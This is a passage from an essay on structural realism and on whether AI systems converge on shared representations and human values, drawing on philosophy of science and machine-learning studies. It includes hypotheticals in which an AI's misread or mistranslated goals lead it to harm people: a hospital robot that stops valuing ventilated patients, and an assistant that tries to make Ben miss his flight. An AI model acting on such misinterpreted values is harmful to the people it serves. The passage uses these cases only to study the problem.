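In Maxwell's theory, light consists of changing electric and magnetic fields. The electric field along the surface must be the same on both sides, which gives 1 + R = T. The magnetic field along the surface must also be the same on both sides. In suitable units, the magnetic field of a wave in glass is n times as strong as its electric field, and reflection reverses one field relative to the other, so 1 − R = nT. These are Fresnel's two equations, but R and T now stand for the strength of a field instead of the movement of a substance.

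Maxwell still thought some kind of ether carried the fields. Physicists dropped it in the early twentieth century, after Einstein's theory of relativity made it unnecessary. The equation stayed the same, and lens makers still use it.

Worrall concludes that we should believe in the structure our theories describe and suspend judgement about the rest. This would explain why Fresnel's theory succeeded, since its equations were right. It would also be consistent with Laudan's examples, because structural realists never claimed that the ether existed.

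Other philosophers accept the history but describe it differently. Psillos thinks "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field all along. Laudan objects that this makes reference too easy, because any word coined to explain something would then refer to whatever the real cause turned out to be. Saatsi (2005) suggests that Fresnel was right about certain properties that more than one kind of thing can have. The derivation fits this reading well because it requires something that matches across the surface and carries energy in the right proportion, and both an elastic substance and an electric field can meet those requirements.

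### Epistemic and ontic versions

Structural realists disagree about why science captures only structure. Epistemic structural realists hold that the relations science describes are relations between real objects, but that we cannot know what those objects are like in themselves. Poincaré held this view, writing that nature would hide the real objects from us forever, while our equations express the relations between them.

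According to ontic structural realism, the world fundamentally consists of structure, with no hidden natures beneath it. James Ladyman, who distinguished this view from epistemic structural realism, argues that the epistemic version does little to solve the problem of theory change, because it still assumes that theories are about certain objects, and the objects change from one theory to the next. Ladyman takes the lasting structure to include facts about what would happen in other circumstances. For instance, Newton explained why the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth by how gravity acts on the Moon's rotation. Einstein replaced Newton's force with curved spacetime, but the explanation still holds in his theory, as does what it implies about how the Moon would behave if it were spinning faster.

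Two learners with the same complete structure have nothing fundamental left to disagree about on the ontic version of structural realism, but on the epistemic version they could still differ about the things that have the structure. Both versions need more than an abstract pattern of relations because, as Max Newman objected in 1928, any collection with enough members can be arranged in such a pattern.

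The history of atoms is a difficulty for the view that we should believe only in the relations a theory describes. Around 1900, many physicists regarded atoms as a convenient fiction that would disappear once they had the right equations. Ludwig Boltzmann replied that they had used atoms to derive those equations, so any historical reason to distrust atoms was also a reason to distrust the equations. Within about ten years, Jean Perrin's measurements had persuaded most of the sceptics, including Poincaré, that atoms were real. Entities sometimes survive theory change, so believing only in structure may be too cautious.

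### How typical is the ether case?

Fresnel's equation passed into the new theory unchanged. Worrall acknowledged that this is unusual, and that old equations more often survive as approximations. For example, Newton's formula for momentum is mv, while Einstein's is mv divided by √(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. At the Earth's orbital speed, the two differ by about five parts in a billion, but at 60% of the speed of light they differ by 25%.

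Structure can also survive a change of theory when no equations are involved. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning, breathing and rusting all released phlogiston, and that smelting put it back into the metal. Lavoisier's oxygen theory held instead that burning takes something in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in both theories, burning, breathing and rusting are one kind of process and smelting is its opposite. This example is closer than Fresnel's equation to what researchers find in neural networks, because networks are more alike in which things they group together than in exact quantities.

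Some transitions between theories are less orderly. Physicists call a limit singular when a theory does not smoothly turn into its neighbour as some quantity approaches zero or infinity. Take two light beams, each of brightness 1, that reach the same point after travelling distances that differ by d. If light travels in rays, the brightness is simply 2. If light is a wave with wavelength λ, it is

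2 + 2 cos(2πd/λ)

As the wavelength shrinks towards zero, the brightness swings between 0 and 4, faster and faster. It doesn't approach 2, even though rays describe light well when wavelengths are short. With d at one millimetre, a wavelength of 500 nanometres gives a brightness of 4, and one of 499.875 nanometres gives 0. Only the average over a small region or a narrow range of wavelengths approaches 2.

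The bright curve that sunlight makes inside a cup is another example. Ray optics predicts infinite brightness along the curve. Wave theory predicts finite brightness there, with fine fringes beside it, and the philosopher Robert Batterman argues that explaining the fringes takes ideas from both theories. Einstein's theory of gravity also approaches Newton's only in a singular limit. Einstein's theory uses a single measure for space and time, which splits into two as the speed of light goes to infinity. Mathematicians could make this limit precise only after rewriting Newton's theory in terms of curved spacetime, which Newton never used.

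Critics of the convergence hypotheses infer that physics may be a patchwork of different concepts for different scales, with no single representation behind them. If so, AI systems trained at different scales might not converge, even with more data.

Given singular limits, a structural realist should claim only that theories share structure for particular quantities at particular scales. Wave theory recovers the predictions of ray optics when we average over a suitable region, so a wave theorist can explain why ray optics works and where it fails. But someone has to choose what to average and over what distance, just as someone has to choose which regions of a gas to compare before temperature can be a natural latent. A system that learned about light only from its finest interference fringes might have no use for the concept of a ray.

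### Theories nobody has thought of

Scientists choose the best available explanation, but only from those they have thought of. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford argues that they have repeatedly overlooked theories that the evidence of the time supported equally well and that later scientists accepted. His main examples are the theories of heredity proposed by Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann. Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. He thinks the worry that several theories might fit the same evidence is serious even when nobody can name a good rival, because we have often been in that position shortly before one appeared.

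A structural realist can answer that the next theory will probably keep today's well-tested equations, at least as approximations. This is reasonable, but it gives little guidance about the rest of a theory. Physicists in 1850 could not have known that later theories would drop the ether but keep the equation for reflection, since both seemed essential to explaining light.

A neural network can learn only the representations that its design allows and that training can reach in small steps. If all current networks have similar designs and training methods, they may all miss the same better representation. Their agreement would then be no better evidence that they are right than physicists' past agreement that the ether existed.

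### Neural networks in the role of theories

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply the no-miracles argument to neural networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Like a theory, a trained network compresses past observations and predicts new ones. They argue that the network's success would be miraculous if its representations did not correspond, at least roughly, to things in the world. They also suggest that this could explain the convergence Huh and colleagues describe, because networks that predict better would be getting closer to the same structure. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) defend the conditional claim that if the argument works for science, it also works for AI systems.

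Laudan's objection also applies to this argument, since a network could predict well while representing something that doesn't exist, as ether theories did. Another problem, specific to networks, is that developers usually test them on examples from the same source as the training data, such as new photographs from the same websites, so a network can do well by learning only the regularities of that source. Many realists restrict their argument to theories that predict something new, as Fresnel's did with the bright spot. The closest equivalent for a network is success under conditions unlike those of its training.

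In another respect, networks are easier to study than old theories. Historians can only argue about whether Fresnel needed the ether, but researchers can change part of a network and run it again. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that a pattern of activity in a network represents something, such as a tree:

1. The pattern carries information about whether a tree is present.
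2. The network uses this information, so it does worse at relevant tasks if researchers remove it.
3. The pattern can be wrong. If researchers insert the pattern for a tree while the network is processing a picture of a lamp post, the network becomes more likely to respond as if there were a tree.

These tests can identify the working parts of a network without relying on what later networks do, which is what Psillos asked historians to do for theories. But the tests cannot show that those parts are true. For example, a network trained on medieval medical texts might represent the four humours in a way that meets all three conditions.

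Ayonrinde and Jaburi also apply the no-miracles argument to researchers' explanations of a network. If an explanation correctly predicts the network's activity at every layer, including after deliberate changes, it probably describes how the network really works. This use is safer because researchers can test the explanation on as many inputs as they like, but it supports conclusions about the network, not about the world.

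Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, asked which view of structure machine learning researchers hold. Culcu sorted five papers by whether they treat individual components as real, whether they describe structure as discovered or imposed, and whether they regard it as physical or mathematical. Three treated representations as useful constructions, and none fitted structural realism. One person classified all five papers, and the sample did not include Huh and colleagues' paper, so the results are weak evidence about the field.

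### Agreement now and survival later

If capable networks share a pattern of relations, use it to predict well in unfamiliar conditions, and keep it through major changes in data and design, a structural realist can conclude that the pattern probably corresponds to something in the world. It doesn't follow that the networks' categories match real kinds of things, or that the exact distances between their vectors mean anything.

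Surviving a change of theory is better evidence for a claim than agreement at one time. In 1840, the physicists who believed in the ether had read the same books and seen the same experiments, so agreement among a hundred of them was not much better evidence than agreement among ten. Fresnel's equation passed a harder test when it survived the change to Maxwell's theory, which had different basic concepts, explained much more, and could have contradicted it.

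Suppose that, before we check whether current models agree on a relation, it is equally likely to be real or an artefact of the text they all learned from. If the models have a 95% chance of agreeing on a real relation and a 90% chance of agreeing on an artefact, their agreement raises the probability that the relation is real only from 50% to about 51%. Now suppose that the next generation learns from very different data and predicts better. If it keeps 90% of the real relations but only 30% of the artefacts, a shared relation that survives has about a 76% chance of being real.

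A relation's survival across generations of models is evidence that it is real only if the new generation could have dropped it had it been an artefact. If developers train the new generation on the same web pages, or on text that older models wrote, artefacts will survive almost as often as real relations. The same doubt applies to science, because physicists learn the old theory as students and often set out to recover it from the new one. Stemeroff (2022) therefore argues that structural realists must show that surviving structure represents the same reality in both theories. Otherwise, its survival might be only what Psillos calls "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice."

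To test premise 2 this way, researchers would record which relations a group of models share and use, before anyone trains their successors. They would then check which of these relations reappear in more capable models that have different designs and are trained on data from other sources. Recording the relations in advance would also answer Kyle Stanford's objection, because nobody could pick out the successful parts with hindsight.

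### When a goal depends on the old categories

A goal may not survive a change of theory, even if the old theory's structure does. An optician who wants lenses that reflect less light can keep that goal when physicists abandon the ether, because it concerns light reaching the eye, but the goal of keeping the ether calm would no longer make sense. Structural realists expect a theory's ontology, the basic kinds of thing it uses to describe the world, to be its least durable part, and people often value things of particular kinds, such as persons and living creatures.

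Peter de Blanc studied this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An artificial agent may have a goal defined over the states in its model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the new model may not contain those states, and the agent then has to decide what its goal means before it can plan. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

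For simple models with a limited number of states, de Blanc proposes translating between the states of an agent's old and new models in whatever way makes the models behave most alike. The agent then values each new state according to the old states it translates into.

A hospital robot can illustrate a simplified version of the method. Its goal is to have as many living patients as possible, and its model has two states, "alive" and "dead". According to the model, a living patient in intensive care has a 90% chance of being alive the next day, and dead patients stay dead. The robot then learns that a ventilator can keep a patient's heart beating after the brain has permanently stopped working. Its new model has three states, with these chances for the next day:

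| Condition today | Brain working, heart beating | Brain stopped, heart beating | Both stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain working, heart beating | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| Brain stopped, heart beating | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| Both stopped | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The goal does not cover patients in the middle condition. If the robot counts them as dead, the new model matches the old one exactly, because patients whose brains work have a 90% chance of being alive the next day and dead patients stay dead. If it counts them as alive, patients whose brains work have a 96% chance of being alive the next day and the others have a 70% chance, and neither figure matches the old 90%. The method therefore classes them as dead, and the robot has no reason to keep their ventilators running.

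A small addition to the old model could reverse this result. Suppose it also contained the rule that living patients have a pulse and dead ones don't. Patients in the middle condition have a pulse, so counting them as dead would break this rule, while counting them as alive would still make the survival figures less accurate. The result then depends on how much weight the method gives to each kind of error, and neither the robot's goal nor the world determines those weights.

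People have faced the same case. In 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed treating permanent loss of brain function as death. It cited the burden on families and hospitals, and the controversy over obtaining organs for transplants. These reasons concern what people care about, and a method that only compares predictions would leave them out. De Blanc recommends studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes, since an agent meant to serve human values would need to do something similar.

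Some concepts related to values may survive changes in theory better than "alive" does. A promise consists largely of relations between people. Ann gives her word, Ben relies on it, and Ben can release her. Almost any discovery about what brains are made of would leave these relations intact. New kinds of people or agents could still create cases that the concept doesn't settle. If an AI system promises Ben a lift and its operator then makes two copies of it, the existing concept does not determine whether one copy, both, or neither owes him a lift.

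For premise 3, this means a system that starts with an accurate human value concept may still have to extend it as its model improves. If several extensions fit the old concept equally well, agreement about the old cases cannot determine which one the system will adopt.

### Concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked

AlphaZero, a chess program from the AI company DeepMind, has concepts that go beyond human ones. It learned by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and became much stronger than any human player. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that its representations still carried information about many concepts that people use, including king safety and piece value. This supports premise 2, because AlphaZero had no human games to copy these concepts from. However, the evidence comes only from chess,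 which has a few exact rules that people invented.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for the concepts that people did not have. Their paper, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, starts from positions in which AlphaZero strongly preferred one line of play to another. The researchers searched for a vector v such that

⟨v, f(x⁺)⟩ > ⟨v, f(x⁻)⟩

where x⁺ is a position from the line AlphaZero preferred, x⁻ is the corresponding position from the line it rejected, and f gives the network's representation. Such a vector picks out something that is present in the better plan and missing from the worse one.

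They then filtered the results for concepts that were teachable and new. To test teachability, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and checked whether its moves in other positions became more like those of the full version. To test novelty, they compared the network's representations of human games with those of AlphaZero's own games, and kept the vectors that AlphaZero's games accounted for better. A concept that passes the novelty test is rare in the records of human play, though some player may have understood it without using it in a recorded game.

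Finally, they tried to teach the concepts to four leading grandmasters. Each player attempted a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new positions involving the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. The size of the improvement is uncertain with so few players, and choosing good moves does not prove that a player has exactly the same concept as AlphaZero.

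Ayonrinde and Jaburi divide a machine's concepts into three groups. Humans already have the first and could learn the second with good explanations. The third, which they call alien concepts, might be beyond human understanding altogether. They conjecture that few or none of the concepts that matter to a system's behaviour are alien, but offer no argument for this. The chess experiment shows that some machine concepts are unfamiliar to people but learnable. It can't show how many are alien, because the researchers discarded any concept they could not teach to another network.

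The result is encouraging for the hope that people and AI systems will be able to translate each other's concepts, because it shows that people can partly catch up when a system outgrows human concepts. But in chess, unlike in most subjects, the grandmasters could check what they had learned against positions with known best moves, and anyone who doubted those moves could play them out and see who won. A system that had developed a new concept of fairness could also give people hundreds of examples. They might learn to predict its judgements perfectly and still have no equivalent of checkmate for testing whether the concept was an improvement.

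## What shared structure and shared evidence leave undetermined

Even if capable systems share a pattern of relations that survives large changes in their data and design, the pattern could relate different things in each system. The systems could also have different theories of what produces their evidence, or predict people equally well using different accounts of what people want. Philosophers call this underdetermination, because several accounts fit all the information the systems have.

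### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that we can know only the structure of the physical world. The mathematician Max Newman replied a year later that if Russell was right, we know almost nothing about it.

A structure, in this debate, is a set of objects together with a list of which objects stand in which relations. Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, give an example with three objects and one relation:

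U = {a₁, a₂, a₃}, r = {(a₁, a₂), (a₂, a₃), (a₁, a₃)}

Three people of different heights have this structure if r is "taller than", and so do three suitcases of different weights if r is "heavier than".

Newman pointed out that the objects don't need to have anything like height or weight in common. In set theory, any list of pairs counts as a relation, so a teapot, a cloud and Mars also have this structure if r consists of the pairs (teapot, cloud), (cloud, Mars) and (teapot, Mars). In Newman's words, "Any collection of things can be organised so as to have structure W", as long as there are the right number of them. If all we know is that some relation among the world's objects has this structure, we know only that there are three objects.

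The objection also applies to a more careful version of structural realism, which keeps a theory's claims about observable things and replaces each term for something unobservable with "some property" or "some relation". For example, the law that decaying radium atoms make a Geiger counter click becomes the claim that there are two properties such that anything with both makes the counter click. Demopoulos and Friedman showed in 1985 that such claims add little, because the structural version is true whenever the original theory has some interpretation that gets everything observable right and contains the right number of unobservable things.

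One could reply that the list of pairs with the teapot in it isn't a real relation. Newman considered this, but the only way he saw to separate real relations from invented ones was to call some of them important without explaining "important", which he thought absurd. David Lewis later held that some relations are simply more natural than others, and that only the more natural ones count. Melia and Saatsi suggest looking at how properties depend on each other by law. The law of gravity connects the masses of two planets to their motions, but no law connects the teapot to Mars through the cloud.

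These replies restore some content to claims about structure, but they require us to know which relations are natural or lawful. Psillos argues that this takes knowledge of more than structure. Ramidi and Scharp illustrate the difficulty with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call an object "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. "Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a date, but a learner that started with "grue" and its counterpart, "bleen", would need a date to define "green". The observed emeralds therefore cannot explain why learners expect emeralds first observed in 2050 or later to be green. If learners agree about this, they must share something besides the data, such as a preference for certain descriptions.

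Another reply appeals to causes. Votsis, defending Russell, argues that we find a structure in our perceptions and attribute it to the particular things that caused them, rather than looking for any relation that happens to fit it. The causal chain that Ramidi and Scharp trace from things to text similarly links an AI model's representations to particular things. A model's vector for "dog" is about dogs because dogs, unlike any teapots someone might arrange in the same pattern, had a part in producing the text.

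This is probably the best answer to Newman for neural networks, but it depends on where the data came from. Two networks with the same structure could therefore represent different things if their data had different histories, and someone with only their vectors could not detect the difference.

### Matching concepts without a dictionary

In practice, vectors alone can reveal more than Newman's argument implies. Newman was free to invent a relation for the second set of objects, but if both sets already have their own distances, most ways of pairing the objects won't preserve those distances.

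For example, suppose one network places a cat and a dog 1 unit apart, the dog and a lorry 4 units apart, and the cat and the lorry 5 units apart. Another network has three unlabelled vectors, P, Q and S. P and S are 1.2 units apart, P and Q are 4.1, and Q and S are 5.2. Q and S are furthest apart, so they must be the cat and the lorry, which makes P the dog. S is close to P, so S is the cat and Q is the lorry. None of the other five possible pairings fits as well. But if the cat and the dog were equally far from the lorry in both networks, the distances alone wouldn't show which of P and S was the cat.

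Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, did this with real models, in the experiment on picture classes that Ramidi and Scharp cite. They averaged the vectors of all the pictures in each class, and did the same for several phrases naming the class. Ten picture classes can be paired with ten names in 3,628,800 ways, and they looked for the pairing that distorted the distances between classes least. Most of the vision models they tested did better than guessing. The best model matched all ten classes correctly on one set of pictures and 80% on another. How a vision model was trained seemed to matter more than its size.

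A nearly optimal pairing can still get most matches wrong. In one comparison, a search method removed about 85% of the avoidable distortion but got only 38% of the matches right, while the best pairing got them all right. The structure determined the answer, but a small error in the structure or the search could have produced a very different one.

Schnaus and colleagues also tried larger sets of classes, choosing sets in which the distances between classes agreed best across the two models. Many sets of fewer than 40 classes could be matched accurately, but accuracy fell as the sets grew. The researchers needed the correct pairing to choose these sets, and they would not have it for an unfamiliar system. They think matching is very unlikely to work for abstract concepts that appear in only one kind of data, such as freedom of speech.

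The method works much better between two models of text. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built a program called vec2vec that translates one model's vectors into another's. They trained it on a million texts from each model, with no text in common. The program had to meet several requirements:

1. A second network, trained to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, should fail to do so.
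2. A vector translated into the other model's space and back should return to where it started.
3. Texts that are close together before translation should be close together afterwards.

To test vec2vec, Jha and colleagues translated a text's vector from one model's format to another's and checked whether the closest of 8,192 candidates was the second model's own vector for that text. When the models were built on different underlying networks, the closest candidate was the right one in 82 to 100% of cases. The translated vectors alone preserved enough meaning for another program to recover some information from up to 80% of a sample of company emails.

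The translation was less reliable on medical records, which differ greatly from the encyclopaedia-based training texts. The rate for such pairs of models fell to between 1 and 60%. For pairs that included CLIP, which was also trained on pictures, the rate ranged from 0 to 72%. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. They assumed that the hidden vectors represented English text, which already rules out most of the things a structure could be about.

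*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) reports that vec2vec does little better than chance at matching pictures with captions. The paper's own method sorts each model's vectors into 30 clusters, then pairs clusters across the two models by how similarly they relate to the other clusters in their own model. It then alternates between guessing which caption belongs to which picture and rotating one set of vectors to fit the guesses. On average, about 15% of the wrong candidates still came out closer than the right one, compared with 50% by chance and 0.06% for CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures. The method usually found the right kind of scene or object but missed the details.

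A few known pairs greatly improve the match. *Platonic Reasoning* (2026) lets a language model reason about other kinds of data without training on paired examples, but even this method uses ten pairs to connect the two sets of representations.

Checking the result also requires known pairs. Schnaus and colleagues found that matching succeeds when two models have similar geometry. In tests covering fields from medicine to astronomy, similarity measured by CKA accounted for 69% of the variation in success. But CKA compares two models' vectors for the same inputs, so it requires known pairs. Without known pairs, researchers don't yet have a reliable way to tell whether two models are similar enough to match. People would therefore need to know what an unfamiliar system was representing in at least some cases before they could translate its concepts with confidence.

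Concepts related to values may be especially hard to match because many of them come in opposites. If a system's representations of help and harm were mirror images, so that every relation involving one had a counterpart involving the other, swapping them would leave all the distances between concepts the same. Real opposites are rarely so symmetrical, and Roads and Love, cited in a review by Ramidi and Scharp, report that the correct pairing stands out more clearly as the number of concepts grows. A rich enough set of concepts might therefore distinguish help from harm, but experiments with pictures of objects and scenes do not test this.

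### Evidence that fits several theories

Even if two learners represent the same things, they may explain them differently. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation, because a prediction always depends on other assumptions. In the 1840s, Uranus was not quite where Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that they knew of every planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, some of them again proposed an unseen planet. But no such planet exists, and this time the theory was wrong, as Einstein showed in 1915.

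The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine extended the argument in 1951 to all our beliefs, including logic and mathematics. On this view, we can keep any belief, whatever we observe, if we change enough of the others. Similarly, when a neural network in training gives a wrong output, the error depends on all its weights together, and many different changes to them would correct it.

Theories that fit the evidence need not be equally good. Worrall distinguishes fitting the data from being supported by them. In 1857, the naturalist Philip Gosse proposed that God had created the world recently, with the fossils already in the rocks. His theory fits every fossil anyone could find, but only because he designed it to, so the fossils do not support it.

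The same distinction applies to equations. Suppose a stone falls 4.9 metres in one second, 19.6 in two and 44.1 in three. According to one theory, the distance is kt², where t is the time in seconds. The first measurement gives k = 4.9, and the theory then correctly predicts the other two. A rival theory uses the formula

4.9t² + c(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3)

The rival theory fits all three measurements for any value of c, because the added term is zero at one, two and three seconds. At four seconds, the first theory predicts 78.4 metres and the rival predicts 78.4 + 6c. On Worrall's view, the second and third measurements support only the first theory, because they could have contradicted it, whereas someone chose the rival's extra term to fit them.

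Success on new data gives a neural network this kind of support, but a network can predict new cases very well without having learned the law a physicist would use.

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network to predict the movements of planets in simulated solar systems, and its predictions were very accurate. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that summarised its answers. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The formulas looked nothing like Newton's law, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had learned shortcuts that worked for orbits rather than general mechanics.

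Johannes Kepler's rules likewise described planetary orbits accurately without reference to force, decades before Newton explained them. The experiment counts against the idea that accurate prediction alone leads a learner to the underlying law. It does not show that AI systems cannot understand gravity, since this network saw only orbits, and a language model that has read physics books can state Newton's law. Two networks that relied on different shortcuts could make the same predictions for every orbit but different predictions for the path of a cannonball.

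Networks with the same outputs can also differ internally. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues studied small networks that each draw one picture by calculating a colour for every position. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly chose the images they liked best and the program produced variations on them. The researchers trained others of the same design in the ordinary way to draw the same pictures.

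The Picbreeder network for a skull had separate controls for meaningful parts of the picture, so changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye and leave the rest intact. In the trained network, those controls were spread over many tangled pieces, and changing a weight usually distorted the picture in ways that made no sense. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have similar problems, but networks that learn one picture face far fewer of the pressures that might push large models towards a common solution.

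More varied data can bring learners closer together. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, trained many small networks on standard problems in mechanics. Each network learned a single quantity for a system and calculated the system's motion from it. Physicists know two such quantities that work. For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, with position x and velocity v, they are

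H = ½mv² + ½kx² and L = ½mv² − ½kx²

The Hamiltonian, H, is the total energy, which stays constant. If a is the acceleration, H changes at the rate mva + kxv, and setting this to zero gives ma = −kx. For the Lagrangian, L, the rule is instead that the rate of change of ∂L/∂v equals ∂L/∂x, which also gives ma = −kx.

In Fu and colleagues' experiment, networks trained only on simple systems tended to learn a Hamiltonian-type theory, then switched to a Lagrangian-type one as more complex systems were added. Networks trained on more systems generally learned more similar theories, although they sometimes split into groups with different theories, and the outcome depended heavily on their random starting weights. This fits the idea that more tasks leave fewer workable solutions. But all the networks had a design suited to theories of this form, so the experiment cannot show that learners with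 other designs would arrive at the same ones.

### Opposite values, identical behaviour

A physicist can use either of the two theories of the spring, because they make the same predictions. But an AI system might use a theory of what people want to decide what to do for them, and two theories that predict the same human behaviour could lead it to act in opposite ways.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number according to how much the person values it. The planner includes all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes, and turns the reward function into behaviour. This behaviour is described by a policy π, which specifies an action for every situation. In symbols, p(R) = π.

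An observer sees the policy and wants to work out R. To see why this is a problem, let −R be the reward function with every number reversed, and let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its reverse. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

A perfectly rational p always chooses the action with the highest reward, so −p always chooses the one with the lowest. For example, suppose Ann promised to drive Ben to the airport and does so.

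| Ann's options | Reward R | Reward −R |
|---|---|---|
| Drive Ben | 1 | −1 |
| Stay in bed | −1 | 1 |
| Choice | Drive Ben (highest) | Drive Ben (lowest) |

In the first explanation, Ann wants to keep her promise and succeeds. In the second, she wants to leave Ben stranded but is so irrational that she always does the opposite of what she wants. A capable assistant that accepted the second explanation would try to make Ben miss his flight.

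Asking Ann wouldn't settle the question, because speaking is an action too. If she always does the opposite of what would serve her goals, she will also say the opposite of what she wants. Watching her in more situations wouldn't help either, because both explanations predict the same behaviour in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows exactly what Ann would do in every situation.

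Every possible reward function is compatible with Ann's behaviour, because her planner might ignore rewards and simply produce the actions she takes. The possible harm is also large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Everitt and colleagues' result that an assistant cannot choose a safe policy without knowing the reward function. Whatever policy it chooses, under some reward function it will fall short by at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

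### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't rule out the idea that Ann fails at everything she tries, even though that idea seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The ordinary and reversed explanations are about equally complex by this measure, because any program for the ordinary one becomes a program for the reversed one if we add short instructions to reverse the planner and the reward.

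Even a small difference in length can matter, because in the usual mathematical version of this preference each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. Twenty extra bits would make an explanation about a million times less probable, which might be enough to reject the reversed one. But which explanation is shorter depends on the programming language, and the same short instructions turn either into the other.

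Other rival explanations may be simpler than the true one. In one, Ann wants nothing and her planner lists what she does. In another, she acts perfectly rationally but wants only to perform whatever action she is performing. Anyone with a program for Ann's behaviour can produce either one by adding a few instructions.

A realistic explanation, by contrast, has to separate what Ann wants from the mistakes she makes. Psychologists have found that irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, affect how much people are willing to pay for things. This bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. To describe Ann realistically, we would have to specify, for each item, how much of the price she would pay reflects her preferences and how much reflects the bias, even though predicting what she pays requires only the total.

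People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. They infer that a realistic explanation contains information that is not in the behaviour, and so is more complex than the degenerate ones. They call this part of their argument a conjecture because nobody has an exact definition of a realistic explanation.

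### The assumptions people bring

People do work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which preferences are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. For example, people might assume that others usually want what they calmly say they want, or that someone who bursts into tears at news did not want to hear it. An AI system that started with enough such assumptions could learn the rest from data.

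One proposal is to treat people's apparent mistakes as the best use of limited time and memory in the environment where human minds evolved. This would greatly restrict the possible planners. But Armstrong and Mindermann think the proposal would be extremely difficult to carry out, and they reject its assumption that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

A stronger reply is that observers can study more than behaviour. If brain scans showed that Ann scores and compares the likely results of her actions, we could reject the idea that she is following a fixed list. But we would still have to decide whether a high score stands for something she wants or something she wants to avoid. If she chose actions whose results scored highly, it would be reasonable to assume that she wants those results, but another scan would not prove this interpretation of the scores.

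Models that converge with one another would not necessarily make the same assumptions as people. The pressures that Huh and colleagues describe, such as more tasks and a bias towards simplicity, select for accurate predictions and simple descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already has perfect predictions and a bias towards simplicity, and still cannot tell what Ann wants. A future system that learned about people only by recording their movements might therefore predict them as well as we do but have no reason to describe their wants as we would.

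This weakens even the modest reading of premise 3. Predicting what people do is useful to a system that deals with them, and a variable that works much like a goal may make this more efficient, since a goal is often more compact than a list of actions. But "bees seek nectar" and "bees try to avoid nectar and always fail" predict the same flights. We choose the first because of how we understand goals, and a system could use the variable without that understanding.

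Language models are in a better position, because their training text is full of people's judgements about what others want. To predict how a story continues, a model has to learn that a character who forgot an appointment probably meant to keep it, and that someone who apologises for losing their temper probably regrets it. Models trained on similar text are therefore likely to learn similar normative assumptions, and these will often be human ones. But this agreement would come from human writing, so it would not support premise 2. A model trained mainly on the writing of one society might learn that society's view of which choices express what a person wants and which are mistakes.

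## Whether language models converge on values, and on whose

If language models learn similar assumptions about people from similar text, they may pick up similar values too. Researchers have tested this by asking models to choose between outcomes, give advice or rate misdeeds. In these studies, a preference means a consistent pattern in a model's answers, whether or not the model has anything like desires.

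Results that seem to conflict often concern different kinds of agreement. Suppose Ann has promised to drive Ben to the airport, and her employer then offers her double pay to work that morning. Of 100 people, 60 say she should keep her promise and 40 say she should work. If three models always say she should work, they agree with one another but not with most people. If they always say she should keep her promise instead, they also agree with the majority, but they never give the answer that 40 people would give. To match the range of human opinion, a model would have to give each answer about as often as people do, or set out both views.

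Matching the range of human answers can conflict with pleasing as many people as possible. If 60% of people say "keep the promise", a model that always says so agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. A model that says so 60% of the time agrees only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Developers who reward each answer that a rater approves of therefore encourage a model to give the majority's answer every time.

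### Utilities fitted to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, in both orders, and required each model to choose the one it preferred.

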